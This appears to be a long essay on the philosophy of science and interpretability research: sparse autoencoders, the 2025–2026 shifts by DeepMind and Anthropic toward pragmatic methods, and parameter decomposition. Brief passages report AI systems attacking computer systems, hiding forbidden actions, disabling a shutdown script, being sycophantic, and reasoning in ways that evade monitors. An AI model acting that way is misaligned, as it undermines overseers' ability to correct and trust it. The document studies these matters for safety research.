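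loss = (*a* − *c*)² + α*c*

This is lowest at *c* = *a* − α/2, or at 0 if *a* is smaller than α/2. With α = 0.4, a feature of strength 1 gets an activity of 0.8, with a loss of 0.04 + 0.32 = 0.36, compared with 0.40 for the correct activity of 1. The SAE cannot make up for the lower activity by lengthening the entry's direction, whose length is fixed at one.

Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind published two remedies in 2024. In a gated SAE, one part of the encoder computes a score for each entry and switches the entry on if the score is positive, while another part estimates how active the entry is. The penalty applies only to the scores, so it no longer pushes the SAE to underestimate the strength of active entries. The on-off step doesn't show which way to adjust the scores during training, so a second reconstruction error, calculated from the scores, is used to train them.

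The JumpReLU SAE uses one calculation and a threshold θ for each entry. A value above θ passes through unchanged, and anything else becomes 0. The penalty is λ for each active entry, however strong it is. In the example with one feature, keeping the entry adds a penalty of λ and dropping it leaves an error of *a*², so the best θ is √λ, or 0.3 when λ is 0.09.

| True strength | Activity with the old penalty (α = 0.4) | Activity with JumpReLU (θ = 0.3) |
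|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.8 | 1 |
| 3 | 2.8 | 3 |

The old penalty subtracts 0.2 from every activity, which is 40 per cent of a weak feature's activity but 7 per cent of a strong one's. JumpReLU sets weak activities to zero and leaves the rest unchanged. The number of active features changes in jumps as a threshold moves, so training has to use values near the threshold to approximate the effect of moving it.

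### Whether the repairs predicted anything new

The remedies for shrinkage let an SAE reconstruct activations more accurately with the same number of active entries. This is a real improvement, but Rajamanoharan and colleagues designed the remedies to produce it, and it is an improvement to the instrument, not a finding about the networks. Prout's followers also spent decades working on their instruments, and that work proved worthwhile only when it led to discoveries about atoms.

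A progressive repair should also improve results it was not designed to improve. If shrinkage had been hiding a network's real features, newer SAEs should detect concepts better, and two of them trained on the same data should agree more. The results are mostly disappointing. Newer designs were not significantly better for probing, and TopK SAEs, which avoid this kind of shrinkage, agreed less across random seeds than older SAEs. TopK was by far the best at recovering known features from artificial data, but BatchTopK, which also avoids shrinkage, recovered very few.

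The remedies also don't remove the cause of absorption. In the example of words beginning with S, the faulty dictionary uses one active entry where the correct one uses two, so a penalty on the number of active entries still favours the faulty one.

The strongest case for calling the programme progressive comes from its discoveries. For example, researchers using a close relative of SAEs found that Claude 3.5 Haiku had selected a possible rhyme before it began the line. Lakatos sometimes wrote that a progressive programme "leads" to the discovery of new facts, and this finding fits that description.

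The finding that a model plans its rhymes does not follow from the theory of superposition, whereas Halley calculated his comet's return from Newton's laws. The finding is a reason to keep SAEs as a tool for exploration, but it is much weaker evidence that dictionary entries are the units in which a network computes. Researchers at Google DeepMind did use the theory to make a risky prediction, that SAE probes would do better on unfamiliar prompts, but the probes did worse.

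Lakatos would also have worried about how poorly the partial solutions fit together. He recognised that researchers could satisfy his rule by adding unrelated claims to a theory, each predicting something new, so he required successive versions of a programme to be connected. Separate fixes for attention heads, layers and multidimensional features fail this requirement if they rest on incompatible ideas of what a feature is.

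### Sharkey's two waves and the objections to them

In June 2025, Sharkey applied Kuhn's ideas to this history and argued that mechanistic interpretability never lacked a paradigm, because it inherited one from computational neuroscience and connectionism, which models thinking with networks of simple units. From these fields it took the ideas that networks represent things, that a representation can be spread across many neurons, and that simple representations combine into more abstract ones. The methods are similar too. In 1959, Hubel and Wiesel found out what single neurons in the brain do by looking for the images that excited them most, and neuroscientists disable parts of a brain much as interpretability researchers ablate parts of a network.

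Within this paradigm, Sharkey sees two "waves", or mini-paradigms. The first, from about 2012 to 2021, focused on neurons and ended in a crisis over polysemantic ones. The second began in 2022 with superposition and sparse dictionaries. He dates its crisis to 2025 and says the final trigger was the DeepMind team's negative results, after which the team gave SAE research lower priority. Sharkey works on parameter decomposition, one of the proposed replacements, so he stands to gain if the second wave is over. But he says that the second wave is still producing good work and that his own approach is not yet a third wave.

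Several readers replied that the field has no good paradigm to give up. One wanted to keep the word "pre-paradigmatic" for fields that have no remotely satisfactory framework for the problems that matter. Sharkey answered that researchers can be unhappy with a paradigm and still have one. He accepted that the field may well be pre-paradigmatic if we see it as a branch of machine learning, but doubted that the label makes much difference to what researchers should do. It does affect how we interpret the failures of SAEs. If the field has no paradigm, those failures belong to one exploratory method, which researchers can drop without rethinking much else.

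Another reader, with a background in neuroscience, doubted that interpretability had inherited these ideas from neuroscience. The reader argued that scientists in nearly every field turn parts of a system up or down to see what happens, and that many of the shared ideas date from a time when neuroscience and artificial intelligence were less separate. This criticism is fair for ablation but less convincing for sparse coding, which neuroscientists had developed long before interpretability researchers took it up.

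A third reader complained that Sharkey had left out the rest of explainable AI, where researchers had already discussed many of the same weaknesses. The history of control experiments partly supports this complaint. Researchers tested saliency maps on networks with random weights in 2018, but results for SAEs on large random models came only in 2025.

The waves also seem too short to be paradigms. The second wave was about three years old when Sharkey declared it in crisis, whereas Bohr's programme ran for 12 years and Prout's for about a century. Comparing them by years may be misleading, because an experiment on a network can take hours while one on a brain takes months. Sharkey also calls the waves only mini-paradigms and suggests that normal science consists of such small shifts. But this weakens the comparison with Kuhn, because if a wave is an episode of normal science, its crisis may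 be an ordinary run of hard puzzles, and we have no particular reason to expect a revolution.

The events of 2025 do not separate neatly into normal science and crisis either. Anthropic published its attribution graphs in the same month as DeepMind's negative results. Feyerabend thought science usually looks like this, with patient work on existing ideas alongside criticism of their foundations. Lakatos suggested that when a programme is degenerating and has no rival, scientists may become unusually sensitive to anomalies and feel they are in a crisis. The mood in the field is therefore weak evidence about SAEs compared with the record of what their repairs predicted.

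### A scorecard for sparse autoencoders

| Rule | What counts most in the SAE record | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Reject a theory when a test contradicts it | SAE probes generalised worse than predicted | Give up |
| Kuhn | Many anomalies and open discontent, but no agreed successor | In crisis, not yet abandoned |
| Lakatos | Superposition predicted new facts; later repairs mostly did not | Degenerating as a theory of features; superseded only when a rival explains its successes and predicts more |
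| Feyerabend | Any deadline for a recovery would be arbitrary | None |
| Laudan, on acceptance | Real successes and at least five unsolved anomalies | Depends on how much each problem counts |
| Laudan, on pursuit | Fast progress at first, slower since | Move effort to a rival if it is solving problems faster |

Whether to accept the programme depends heavily on how we weight its problems. Suppose we credit it with solving three: explaining polysemantic neurons, finding concepts nobody had named, and providing parts for circuits. We then subtract five: the missing definition, splitting, absorption, multidimensional features and geometry. If all eight problems count equally, the score is 3 − 5 = −2. If explaining polysemantic neurons counts four times as much as any other problem, the score is 6 − 5 = +1. Reasonable people could choose either set of weights.

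The rules disagree most about what to do while the replacements are immature. Lakatos would protect a promising young programme from a powerful rival, but he would not consider the old programme defeated until the new one could also explain the old one's successes. Laudan would let researchers switch earlier, once the new programme is improving faster than the old one. Neither would treat a decision to switch as proof that the earlier findings were false. DeepMind's decision to give SAE research lower priority is easy to defend as a choice about what to pursue, but it does not refute superposition or justify discarding an SAE finding that interventions on the model have confirmed.

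## Telling a change of standards from a failed programme

A programme can lose or regain supporters without any new test result. Researchers may decide that its answers do not make sense of anything, or they may learn to think in its terms and find that the answers make sense. Historians have documented both in physics, and their cases can help us judge why the interpretability teams at Google DeepMind and Anthropic moved away from trying to explain neural networks completely.

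### Intelligibility and the skills of scientists

The philosopher Henk de Regt, in *Understanding Scientific Understanding* (2017), calls a theory intelligible if scientists can recognise its characteristic consequences without exact calculation. One of his examples, from earlier work with Dennis Dieks, is the theory that a gas consists of moving molecules. When a gas is heated in a sealed container, its molecules move faster and hit the walls harder and more often, so the pressure must rise. Anyone who knows the theory can see this, and needs a calculation only to find the size of the increase.

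On De Regt's account, intelligibility depends on people's skills as well as on the theory, so a theory that baffles one generation may be easy for the next. Scientists need an intelligible theory to understand a phenomenon, but the theory must also be consistent and fit the evidence. De Regt does not treat intelligibility as a sign that a theory is true.

The criterion carries over to neural networks. Someone who knows that a small network does modular addition by rotation can predict that removing most of its frequencies will narrow the gap between the right answer and the alternatives. Someone who has only the weights can calculate any output but can predict almost none without doing the calculation. Researchers could measure this difference by asking people who have studied an explanation to predict whether each of 20 interventions will raise or lower a certain output. Someone guessing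 would get about 10 right on average, and 15 or more only about 2 per cent of the time.

The historian Peter Dear, in *The Intelligibility of Nature* (2006), describes science as a combination of making sense of the world and doing things with it. Scientists usually take a technique that works as evidence that the theory behind it is true, and cite the theory to explain why the technique works. But either activity can succeed without the other, and Dear's cases, which run from the seventeenth century to quantum physics, show that ideas of what makes sense have changed repeatedly. Ambitious interpretability, which aims at a full account of how a network works, is mainly an attempt to make sense of networks, while pragmatic interpretability, which measures progress on practical tasks, is mainly an attempt to do things with them.

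### Gravity without a mechanism

In 1687, Newton proposed that any two pieces of matter attract each other across empty space. In modern notation, the force is

*F* = *Gm*₁*m*₂/*r*²

where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the masses, *r* is the distance between them and *G* is a constant. Many of the best physicists of the time thought that this explained nothing. Following Descartes, they expected an explanation to show how matter pushes on other matter, and they believed that whirlpools of fine material, called vortices, carried the planets round the sun.

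Christiaan Huygens accepted that the force on the planets weakens with the square of the distance. But he could see no mechanism that would make all particles of matter attract each other, so he rejected that idea, and in a 1690 letter to Leibniz he called it absurd. Leibniz, who had published his own vortex theory the year before, later argued that attraction across empty space would require a perpetual miracle. Newton himself wrote in 1693 that it was absurd to think matter could act at a distance with nothing in between, and in 1713 he declined to guess at a cause.

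Huygens also found a way to test the disagreement. A spinning planet bulges at the equator, and the size of the bulge depends on whether all its parts attract one another. Let *m* be the ratio of the centrifugal effect to gravity at the equator, about 1/289 for the Earth. The flattening, meaning the fraction by which the polar radius falls short of the equatorial one, is then

- *m*/2, or 1/578, if gravity pulls everything towards the centre only, as Huygens assumed
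- 5*m*/4, or about 1/231, if all parts of an evenly dense Earth attract one another, as Newton assumed

These figures correspond to bulges of about 11 and 28 kilometres. The true bulge is about 21 kilometres, which Newton's theory can explain because a planet with a dense core should fall between the two values.

The vortex theory explained why all the planets then known go round the sun in the same direction and in nearly the same plane, since a whirlpool would carry them that way. Newton's law of gravity allows orbits in any direction, and Newton attributed the pattern to God. Physicists who gave up vortices therefore lost an explanation of the pattern, and they had to wait until the 1790s for Laplace to suggest that the planets had formed from a single rotating cloud.

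Newton's theory passed further tests in the eighteenth century. In 1747, the mathematician Alexis Clairaut calculated that the moon's orbit should turn at only half the observed rate, and proposed adding a term to the law. Two years later, he found that a more careful calculation gave the right rate without the extra term. Nobody had found a mechanism for gravity, but physicists had learned to reason with attraction and no longer felt they needed one. Attraction, which Huygens had called absurd, became a model for other explanations. Laplace used forces between particles to explain why liquids rise in narrow tubes, and in 1847 Hermann von Helmholtz held that nature could be fully intelligible only if all phenomena could be reduced to attractive and repulsive forces that depend only on distance.

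The standard later changed again. Nineteenth-century physicists explained electricity and magnetism by fields that act from point to point, and in Einstein's 1915 theory changes in gravity travel at the speed of light. Huygens and Leibniz were therefore partly right to distrust instant action at a distance, although Einstein's theory looks nothing like a vortex. Their objection was a good reason to think Newton's law incomplete, but not to reject it.

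### Pictures of the atom

In Niels Bohr's 1913 model, electrons circle the nucleus like planets, and physicists could picture what an atom was doing. In 1925, Werner Heisenberg abandoned the orbits. His matrix mechanics used tables of numbers for quantities that experimenters could measure, such as the frequency and intensity of emitted light, and offered no picture of the atom. Erwin Schrödinger's wave mechanics followed in 1926. Schrödinger wrote that the difficult algebra and lack of visualisability of Heisenberg's theory repelled him, and Heisenberg told a colleague that Schrödinger's remarks on visualisability were rubbish.

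In the same year, Schrödinger argued that the two theories were mathematically equivalent, so measurements on atoms could not favour either. Many physicists still preferred wave mechanics, because they had spent years solving similar equations and could see what the solutions would look like. With matrix mechanics, Wolfgang Pauli had needed a long and ingenious calculation to get the energy levels of hydrogen. The preference illustrates de Regt's point that intelligibility depends on scientists' skills.

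Part of Schrödinger's view could be tested, however. He hoped that the waves were real and spread out in ordinary space. But the wave for two electrons needs six dimensions, and for *N* electrons it needs 3*N*, so it is not a wave in ordinary space. It also tends to spread out, while a detector finds each electron in one place. Max Born proposed in 1926 that the wave gives the probabilities of finding particles, and most physicists adopted this view in place of Schrödinger's while keeping his equation.

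In 1927, Heisenberg redefined the German word for "visualisable" to suit his own theory. He wrote that we understand a theory in this sense if we can see its qualitative experimental consequences in all simple cases and know that it contains no contradictions. De Regt's criterion descends from this definition. The criterion is good for people who want to use a theory, but someone who expects an explanation to show what is really there could fairly object that one side of the dispute wrote the definition.

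In both histories, people abandon a theory or an approach for three kinds of reason. It can fail a test, as Schrödinger's idea of real waves did. People's needs can change, so that a sound approach no longer helps with their most pressing problem. Or their standards can change, so that they accept or reject a kind of explanation they would once have judged differently.

### Google DeepMind's reasons

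In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published in December 2025, Neel Nanda and his team at Google DeepMind explained why they had spent the past year moving away from reverse-engineering. They had been disappointed by their own progress and that of others. Models had also become capable enough for researchers to study new questions by experiment. And most existing techniques worked poorly on the behaviour that now mattered, that of large models carrying out long tasks in complex environments and reasoning at length in writing. The essay's longer argument adds two more reasons, which are included in the table.

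| Stated reason | Kind of reason |
|---|---|
| Ambitious work made disappointing progress | Failed test, though against a loosely stated expectation |
| SAE probes did not generalise better, as the team had predicted | Failed test |
| Techniques struggle with today's important behaviour | Partly failed test, partly changed need |
| Capable models make new questions open to experiment | Changed need |
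| Incomplete understanding has been enough for useful work | Changed standard |

Whether the struggling techniques have failed or are being judged by a new standard depends on what the programme promised. A description of a circuit in a small model is no less accurate because companies now build agents. But ambitious interpretability was supposed to lead to an explanation of any network, including the largest, so slow progress on large networks counts against it.

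The change of standard is clearest in Nanda's talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, from the day after the essay appeared. He recalled that in early 2024 he had asked whether his team was on track to find a complete interpretable decomposition of a model. Later he asked, "what can we do with this technique?" An honest answer to the first question might have been "perhaps, in ten years", which doesn't help someone who needs to know what the technique can do.

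A few months earlier, in an interview with the podcast host Wiblin, Nanda had called the field's most ambitious vision probably dead. He saw no route to a deep and reliable understanding of AI systems' thinking before competition led companies to deploy systems at or above human level. This judgement was about the deadline as much as the method. He had come to expect a high chance of a moderately important result instead of a low chance of an enormously important one.

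The same result can also succeed by one standard and fail by another. The interview suggests that picking up 90 per cent of a model's concepts 90 per cent of the time would be a real help. If this means that a method recognises nine concepts in ten, each on nine occasions in ten, it catches about 81 per cent of all uses. That is not enough for someone who wants proof that a model is not deceiving anyone, because the deception could be in the missing 19 per cent, but it is valuable to someone who combines several imperfect safeguards. Three safeguards that each miss 19 per cent would together miss about 0.7 per cent if their misses were independent, although a model skilled at hiding something might well evade all three.

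The team's new standard also rests on a guess that networks have some legible structure, which accounts for the main features of their behaviour, and a long tail of messy rules of thumb that also affect performance. The team is willing to ignore the tail, or to put limits on its effect. Little is lost if dangerous behaviour comes from the legible structure, but if it comes from the tail, an explanation can meet the new standard and still omit what people most need to know.

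The team wanted a larger share of researchers to work pragmatically, and it admitted that "in a strictly technical sense" it was giving up on complete reverse-engineering. It did not say that complete reverse-engineering is impossible or that others should stop pursuing it.

### The two-week check

The team also changed how long it lets researchers follow their curiosity. They start in a setting likely to be fruitful, such as the records of a new model's training. After a fixed period, which the team aims to keep to two weeks, they look for an objective task that shows whether they have found anything true and useful. If they find none, Nanda recommends trying a different approach to the same problem or switching to another problem. Researchers may extend the period, but the team advises them to do so only once and to set a limit in advance.

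The rule allows researchers to choose the task after seeing their results, and the task can be as simple as correctly predicting what a certain intervention will do. This is close to de Regt's criterion, since researchers must see a consequence of their idea and check it. The team also accepts longer periods where experiments are slow, as in designing new kinds of network.

Still, a strict version of the rule would have ended some good work early. Olah and colleagues described superposition in *Zoom In* in 2020, and two years passed before *Toy Models of Superposition* tested it properly. Clairaut also took two years to discover that the error was in his calculation, not in Newton's law. The rule works better for choosing among many ideas that are easy to test than for deciding whether one difficult idea deserves years of work. The team replies that researchers more often persist too long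 than give up too soon, but this is an impression rather than a measurement.

### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic's interpretability team announced its own change on 3 December 2026. Lindsey writes that the team used to focus on breaking networks into interpretable components and describing how these interact to produce behaviour. Over the previous year, he writes, it had moved towards work that should help with safety soon, and towards describing model cognition "at different levels of abstraction".

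The first reasons he gives are that needs have changed. People can often catch misbehaviour by reading what a model writes while it reasons, but this may be getting harder. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. If models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, people will have to read the activations to catch misbehaviour.

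The other pressing need is to investigate incidents. AI systems, including Claude, have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up actions their instructions forbade. Investigators want to know what the model was "thinking" and which circumstances led it to act, and the team has recently put much of its effort into such cases. The team also wants to predict how training will shape a model's behaviour.

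These needs would justify the move even if the old programme had been going well, so the move is not evidence that it failed. Anthropic's reasons also differ from Google DeepMind's, and the difference affects the choice of method. In 2025, the DeepMind team recommended reading a model's written reasoning before trying anything more elaborate, which had been enough to explain why Gemini disabled a shutdown script. A year later, Anthropic argued for looking inside the model partly because written reasoning was becoming less reliable. Needs can change back, so they are a weak reason to discard a method permanently.

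Researchers who turn to other levels of description are changing the standard for an explanation. The older standard required an account of a network's parts and their interactions, which is also what the philosophers called new mechanists require. A higher-level description can be correct without such an account, just as a doctor can correctly say that a patient is frightened without tracing any neurons.

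The Jacobian lens, another recent method from the team, may be an example. It reads out concepts that a model represents partway through its computation. A Jacobian is a table of how much each output changes when each input changes slightly. The lens averages these tables over many positions in a text, and some positions are noisy enough to spoil the average. If the true effect on one output is 3, but one position in ten gives −57, the average is (9 × 3 − 57) ÷ 10 = −3, which has the wrong sign. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved version that sorts the activations into clusters, calculates a table for each and learns how much weight to give each table, which mostly means discarding the bad ones. This version more reliably revealed the intermediate results that a model uses in its reasoning. Those who hold the old standard would still ask which components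 produce these results.

### The case for the ambitious aim

Defenders of ambitious interpretability argue that a full account of a network is worth the wait. They say that knowing why a fix works, and not only that it works, may give people warning before it fails. They compare this to debugging a program by pausing it and inspecting everything, instead of printing a few values and guessing. Inspecting everything often reveals mistaken assumptions that the programmer had never thought to question. Defenders also expect general knowledge of networks to remain useful even if future systems do not resemble today's models.

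Researchers who study circuits deny that their programme has stalled. A well-known circuit from 2022, which completes sentences about one person giving something to another, contains more than two dozen attention heads with 64 channels each, or over 1,500 channels in total, and leaves out the model's MLP layers. In networks trained to have few connections, researchers have explained behaviour of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. They also used a harder test, replacing everything outside the circuit with its average over all kinds of training text rather than just task sentences. The comparison is not quite fair, because these networks were built to be simple, while the 2022 circuit came from an ordinary one.

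Every existing technique scores zero on the strictest available measures. Defenders conclude that the field has plenty of room for measurable progress and should reward papers that use stricter tests. A sceptic could cite the same scores as proof of failure. The scores cannot settle the dispute because the two sides disagree about how far along the programme should be by now.

Critics reply that full understanding is unattainable, because a large model contains too much detail for anyone to hold in mind. Looking up details as needed does not solve the problem, since a person can be certain of an answer about one behaviour only after ruling out hidden structure anywhere in the model that would change the answer. If defenders settle for good arguments that fall short of certainty, critics see little difference between them and pragmatists. This objection is strong against the promise of certainty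 but weaker against the research itself, and at least one critic who makes it wants most of that research to continue.

Another objection to the DeepMind approach is that nobody can predict how a breakthrough will be useful. Newton could not have foreseen how mechanics would change the world, especially before he developed the theory, and a rule favouring results within ten years would have discouraged him from looking for it. The usual answer is that most progress comes from small improvements. The DeepMind team concedes that the most important insights may come from undirected work and wants part of the field to do it. But the team believes too many researchers already choose such work because it suits their tastes.

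The example of Newton also needs a comparison group. Huygens and Leibniz were just as curious and able, but their work on vortices led to no further progress. People remember the curiosity that led to discoveries, so famous cases are a poor guide to how often curiosity succeeds.

In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Christopher Potts responds to several sceptical claims. He disagrees that networks are too complex to explain, because people built them and can inspect them fully, while biologists still study systems that are far harder to study. He also disagrees that engineers can manage without theory, since structural engineers still need models of wind. Finally, he rejects the charge that interpretability never improves anything. For instance, researchers who studied how transformers keep track of word order found better schemes for doing so, which helped models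 handle much longer texts.

This last answer depends on Potts's broad definition of interpretability, which includes any careful analysis of how networks learn and behave. The breadth makes his claim easier to defend but gives less support to circuits or SAEs in particular. He concedes most on safety. When GPT-4o became extremely sycophantic in 2025, people noticed the problem from its behaviour, found the causes by informal analysis, and corrected them by changing its post-training and system prompt. As far as is publicly known, circuit analysis played no part. If his own livelihood depended on assessing a model's risk, Potts would rely mainly on adversarial testing for now and invest in interpretability for when such tests stop working.

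A few months later, Anthropic's steering of Claude Sonnet 4.5 came close to the success he had been missing. But the steering needed only a single direction, so it is better evidence for looking inside models than for explaining them completely.

### Whether the aim was misconceived

In AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argue that nobody should have expected the ambitious programme to work. Networks are complex systems, which scientists usually study from the top down, as meteorologists study weather without following each molecule of air. A leading model's weights take up terabytes, while an explanation that a person can keep in mind takes up perhaps a kilobyte, a billion times less. If such a short explanation captured the model's abilities, engineers could presumably build a far smaller model with the same abilities.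 The explanation will also leave out the rare cases in which many dangers arise.

The size comparison is less damaging than it looks, because an explanation can show how a model retrieves facts without listing them, just as a page can explain how a library works without containing the books. The modular-addition network also shows that a mechanism sometimes has a compact explanation. The point about rare cases is much stronger, but it applies equally to the pragmatic standard and the top-down methods that Hendrycks and Hiscott prefer.

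They also argue from a list of disappointing results. A neuron in the language model BERT seemed to respond to one kind of sentence, but on a different dataset it responded most strongly to other kinds. Google DeepMind researchers spent months finding a group of components that performed a task in Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, but these components did less well when the format of the task changed slightly. These failed tests count against the particular claims, whatever one thinks of complex systems.

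Better techniques might succeed if the existing ones were at fault, but they would be wasted effort if the aim was misconceived. A list of failures cannot by itself show which argument is right, because both predict failures. Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend representation engineering, a method Hendrycks helped to develop, which reads and changes patterns across many neurons. Its successes show that people can control some of a model's behaviour without knowing the mechanism, much as Newton's followers could predict the motions of planets without knowing what caused gravity. These successes do not show that no mechanism can be found.

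### Practical scores and understanding

Yogesh makes nearly the opposite complaint about the pragmatic approach. He describes two scoreboards, one for understanding and one for improving a chosen measure, and fears that the second will displace the first. Studying a model's internals takes resources that simpler methods don't need. If both are judged on the same practical measure, the interpretability work that survives will be the work that beat the simpler methods, which may not be the work that taught researchers the most.

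Some practical tasks, such as uncovering a hidden goal, reward understanding directly. The worry remains for findings that nobody can yet turn into a task, and it is about how funders will apply the approach. *Balancing Rigor and Utility* adds that the DeepMind team did not explain how researchers would notice when a measure has stopped tracking their real goal.

Dear's history suggests that the outcome is not inevitable. Eighteenth-century physicists judged Newton's theory largely by how well they could calculate with it, and in doing so learned to find it intelligible. Practical success led to a new standard of understanding, but it also made it easier to stop asking what causes gravity.

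### Single neurons reconsidered

A change of standards can rescue a programme as well as end one. In October 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers had been wrong to give up on single neurons. He had worked on the 2020 study of the neuron that responds to both cats and cars, and now works at Goodfire.

In 2023, OpenAI's automated study of neurons in a language model found only about 1.7 per cent interpretable, even by its most generous measure. Counting each neuron's positive and negative sides separately, Cammarata estimates that in a newer model, Qwen3-32B, about 90 per cent have one main function, another 7 per cent have two related functions, and only 2 to 4 per cent remain unexplained. He attributes most apparent mixtures of functions to a neuron's original function expanding during training. For example, one neuron first detected the letters "iy",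 then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy".

At least three things changed between the two figures. The models are different, the tools are better, and a neuron with small related offshoots now counts as having one function. Cammarata says the number depends on what counts as "one thing" and on how much weight weak activity is given, and he does not think a single score is important. Researchers could separate the causes by rating the new neurons by the old rules and the old neurons with the new tools. Until they do, it will be unclear how much of the rise from 1.7 to 90 per cent comes from discovery and how much from the new way of counting.

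Some of his evidence is less exposed to this problem. Almost no neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1 had seemed interpretable. He retrained the network with modern improvements to its design but the same size and training data, and judged 99 to 100 per cent of the new last-layer neurons easy to interpret. He also re-examined the circuit that first suggested superposition, in which a feature for cars appeared to spread into neurons for dogs. The original researchers had supposed that later neurons recover the car feature from this combination. Cammarata reports that nothing in the network does so. Others can check this claim about the network's connections whatever they think a neuron's function is. If it is correct, one of the original reasons for abandoning single neurons was a mistake, though superposition certainly still occurs in the toy models.

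### Signs of each kind of abandonment

People who announce a change of direction usually give several reasons at once, and they choose which to stress. A judge can learn more by checking whether the programme's old claims still hold. When a programme has failed a test, someone can name a claim that turned out to be false, as physicists could with Schrödinger's claim that his waves were real. The DeepMind team can name its prediction about SAE probes. But neither laboratory's change of priorities weakens the evidence for findings such as Claude no longer answering "Austin" when researchers swap Texas for California.

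It also helps to score the old results again by the old standard, which requires a record of what researchers said the programme would achieve. If the results look as good as they did when they were new, the standard or the need has changed. If they look worse, new evidence has weakened them, as happened to labels for SAE latents when researchers obtained similar labels from random networks.

Another clue is whether the researchers would have made the same choice if they had 30 years. Nanda's doubts concern what is achievable before companies deploy very powerful systems, so he might have chosen differently with more time. Hendrycks and Hiscott would not have, since they think the aim was wrong. A funder that can wait longer than a company has reason to give less weight to arguments about time, but not to arguments about the aim.

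Another sign is whether the new programme answers the old one's questions. A successor that wins on evidence normally answers most of them. If people have stopped asking some of them, as they stopped asking why the planets all circle in one direction, the successor may have won partly because interest moved to different questions. In interpretability, the question that could be dropped this way is how a network's parts produce its behaviour. A method can score well on other things without helping someone who needs that answer.

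Changed needs sometimes expose a real error. In the interview with Wiblin, Nanda describes a method that made a language model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The model even gave directions to Rome, so researchers seemed to have rewritten a fact. Later work suggested that they had instead added a new record so strong that it overrode the old one. After a mention of the Eiffel Tower, the altered model would say that Barack Obama was born in Rome. The difference hardly mattered to people who wanted to learn whether models store connected facts, but it matters a great deal to anyone who wants to delete knowledge of biological weapons, because an attacker can remove an addition more easily than recreate something that is gone. When needs are said to have changed, a judge should therefore ask whether anyone has tested the old findings against the new needs.

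## Judging replacements that take weights as the unit of explanation

Some researchers hope to replace sparse autoencoders (SAEs) by studying a network's weights instead of its activations. They apply parameter decomposition to existing networks and use weight-sparse training to build new networks with so few connections that people can trace them.

A new programme usually has fewer known faults than an old one because fewer people have looked for them. It is fairer to judge the new programme by which of the old one's anomalies it resolves, what new predictions it makes, and what it fails to explain that the old one could.

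### What a successor can lose

Philosophers use the term "Kuhn loss" for an explanation that disappears when scientists replace one theory with another. Kuhn gives an example from chemistry in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*. Many eighteenth-century chemists believed that a metal consists of its calx, an earthy substance, and phlogiston, a substance that escapes when the metal is heated in air. The shared phlogiston explained why metals resemble one another much more than their calxes do. But a metal gains weight as it turns into calx (100 grams of mercury yield about 108 grams of calx). Lavoisier explained the gain by oxygen from the air. In his theory metals are elements with no ingredient in common, so chemists could no longer explain their resemblance. Physicists explained it only around 1900, when they proposed that metals contain freely moving electrons.

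Kuhn also called rival paradigms incommensurable, meaning that they lack a common measure. Their supporters may use the same terms differently and disagree about which problems a theory should solve. The older chemists thought the calx was simple and the metal a compound, while Lavoisier thought the reverse. Still, both sides could weigh the mercury and accept the result. Interventions on the original network can play a similar role in interpretability, because people can agree on what the network did even if they disagree about the units of explanation.

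### How parameter decomposition works

Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, set three conditions for splitting a network's weights into components:

- The components add up to the original weights.
- The network needs as few of them as possible for any one input.
- Each component is as simple as possible.

They call the first condition faithfulness, in a narrower sense than usual. It is stricter than a match between outputs, because two networks can behave identically and have different weights.

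The smallest useful example is a matrix with 2 and 3 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, which turns the input (*x*, *y*) into (2*x*, 3*y*). It is the sum of a matrix that contains only the 2 and a matrix that contains only the 3. Each of these parts has rank one, meaning it reads a single direction in its input and writes along a single direction in its output. On the input (1, 0), the part with the 2 gives the full answer, (2, 0), and the part with the 3 gives (0, 0), so we could remove the part with the 3 without changing the output for this input.

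Other ways of dividing the matrix also give the right total. For example, one part could have rows (1, 1) and (1.5, 1.5), and the other could have rows (1, −1) and (−1.5, 1.5).

| Division | Adds up to the original | Parts needed for (1, 0) | Rank of each part |
|---|---|---|---|
| No division | Yes | 1 | 2 |
| The 2 and the 3 separately | Yes | 1 | 1 |
| The mixed parts | Yes | 2 | 1 |

If the inputs are always (1, 0) or (0, 1), separating the 2 from the 3 is best. If they are always (1, 1) or (1, −1), the mixed parts are better because each input needs only one of them. The components therefore depend on the data as well as the weights, so a decomposition made with one kind of text may be wrong for another.

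Braun and colleagues' training procedure first estimates how much each component contributes to the output for a given input. It then runs the network with only the largest contributors and adjusts them so that the output matches the original network's. Two penalties push the components to sum to the original network's weights and to have low rank.

The researchers tested this method on small networks whose mechanisms they knew. In the toy model that stores five features in two dimensions, it found one component for each feature. The components pointed in almost exactly the right directions, with an average cosine similarity of 0.998, but were about 11 per cent too short, much like the shrinkage in early SAEs. Singular value decomposition, a standard way to split a matrix, could have found at most two components. In another network, 50 neurons computed 100 simple functions, and the method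 largely separated the functions, even when the researchers spread the neurons over two layers. Some components mixed two functions, more often in the two-layer version.

The method was too sensitive to its settings and too computationally demanding for real models. Each component could be as large as the whole network, so 10,000 components for a network with 28 million weights would take up to 280 billion numbers. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) pursued the same aims with less computation by using rank-one components. For a 768 by 3,072 matrix, such a component takes 3,840 numbers instead of 2.4 million.

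### From toy networks to language models

In *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*, Christensen and Smith (2025) applied the less computationally demanding method to a two-layer transformer that had learned to copy words by induction, and recovered the expected two steps. Five of the six matrices they examined needed one component each. The sixth, which passes on the identity of the word to be copied, needed 11, presumably because it has to distinguish 128 possible words.

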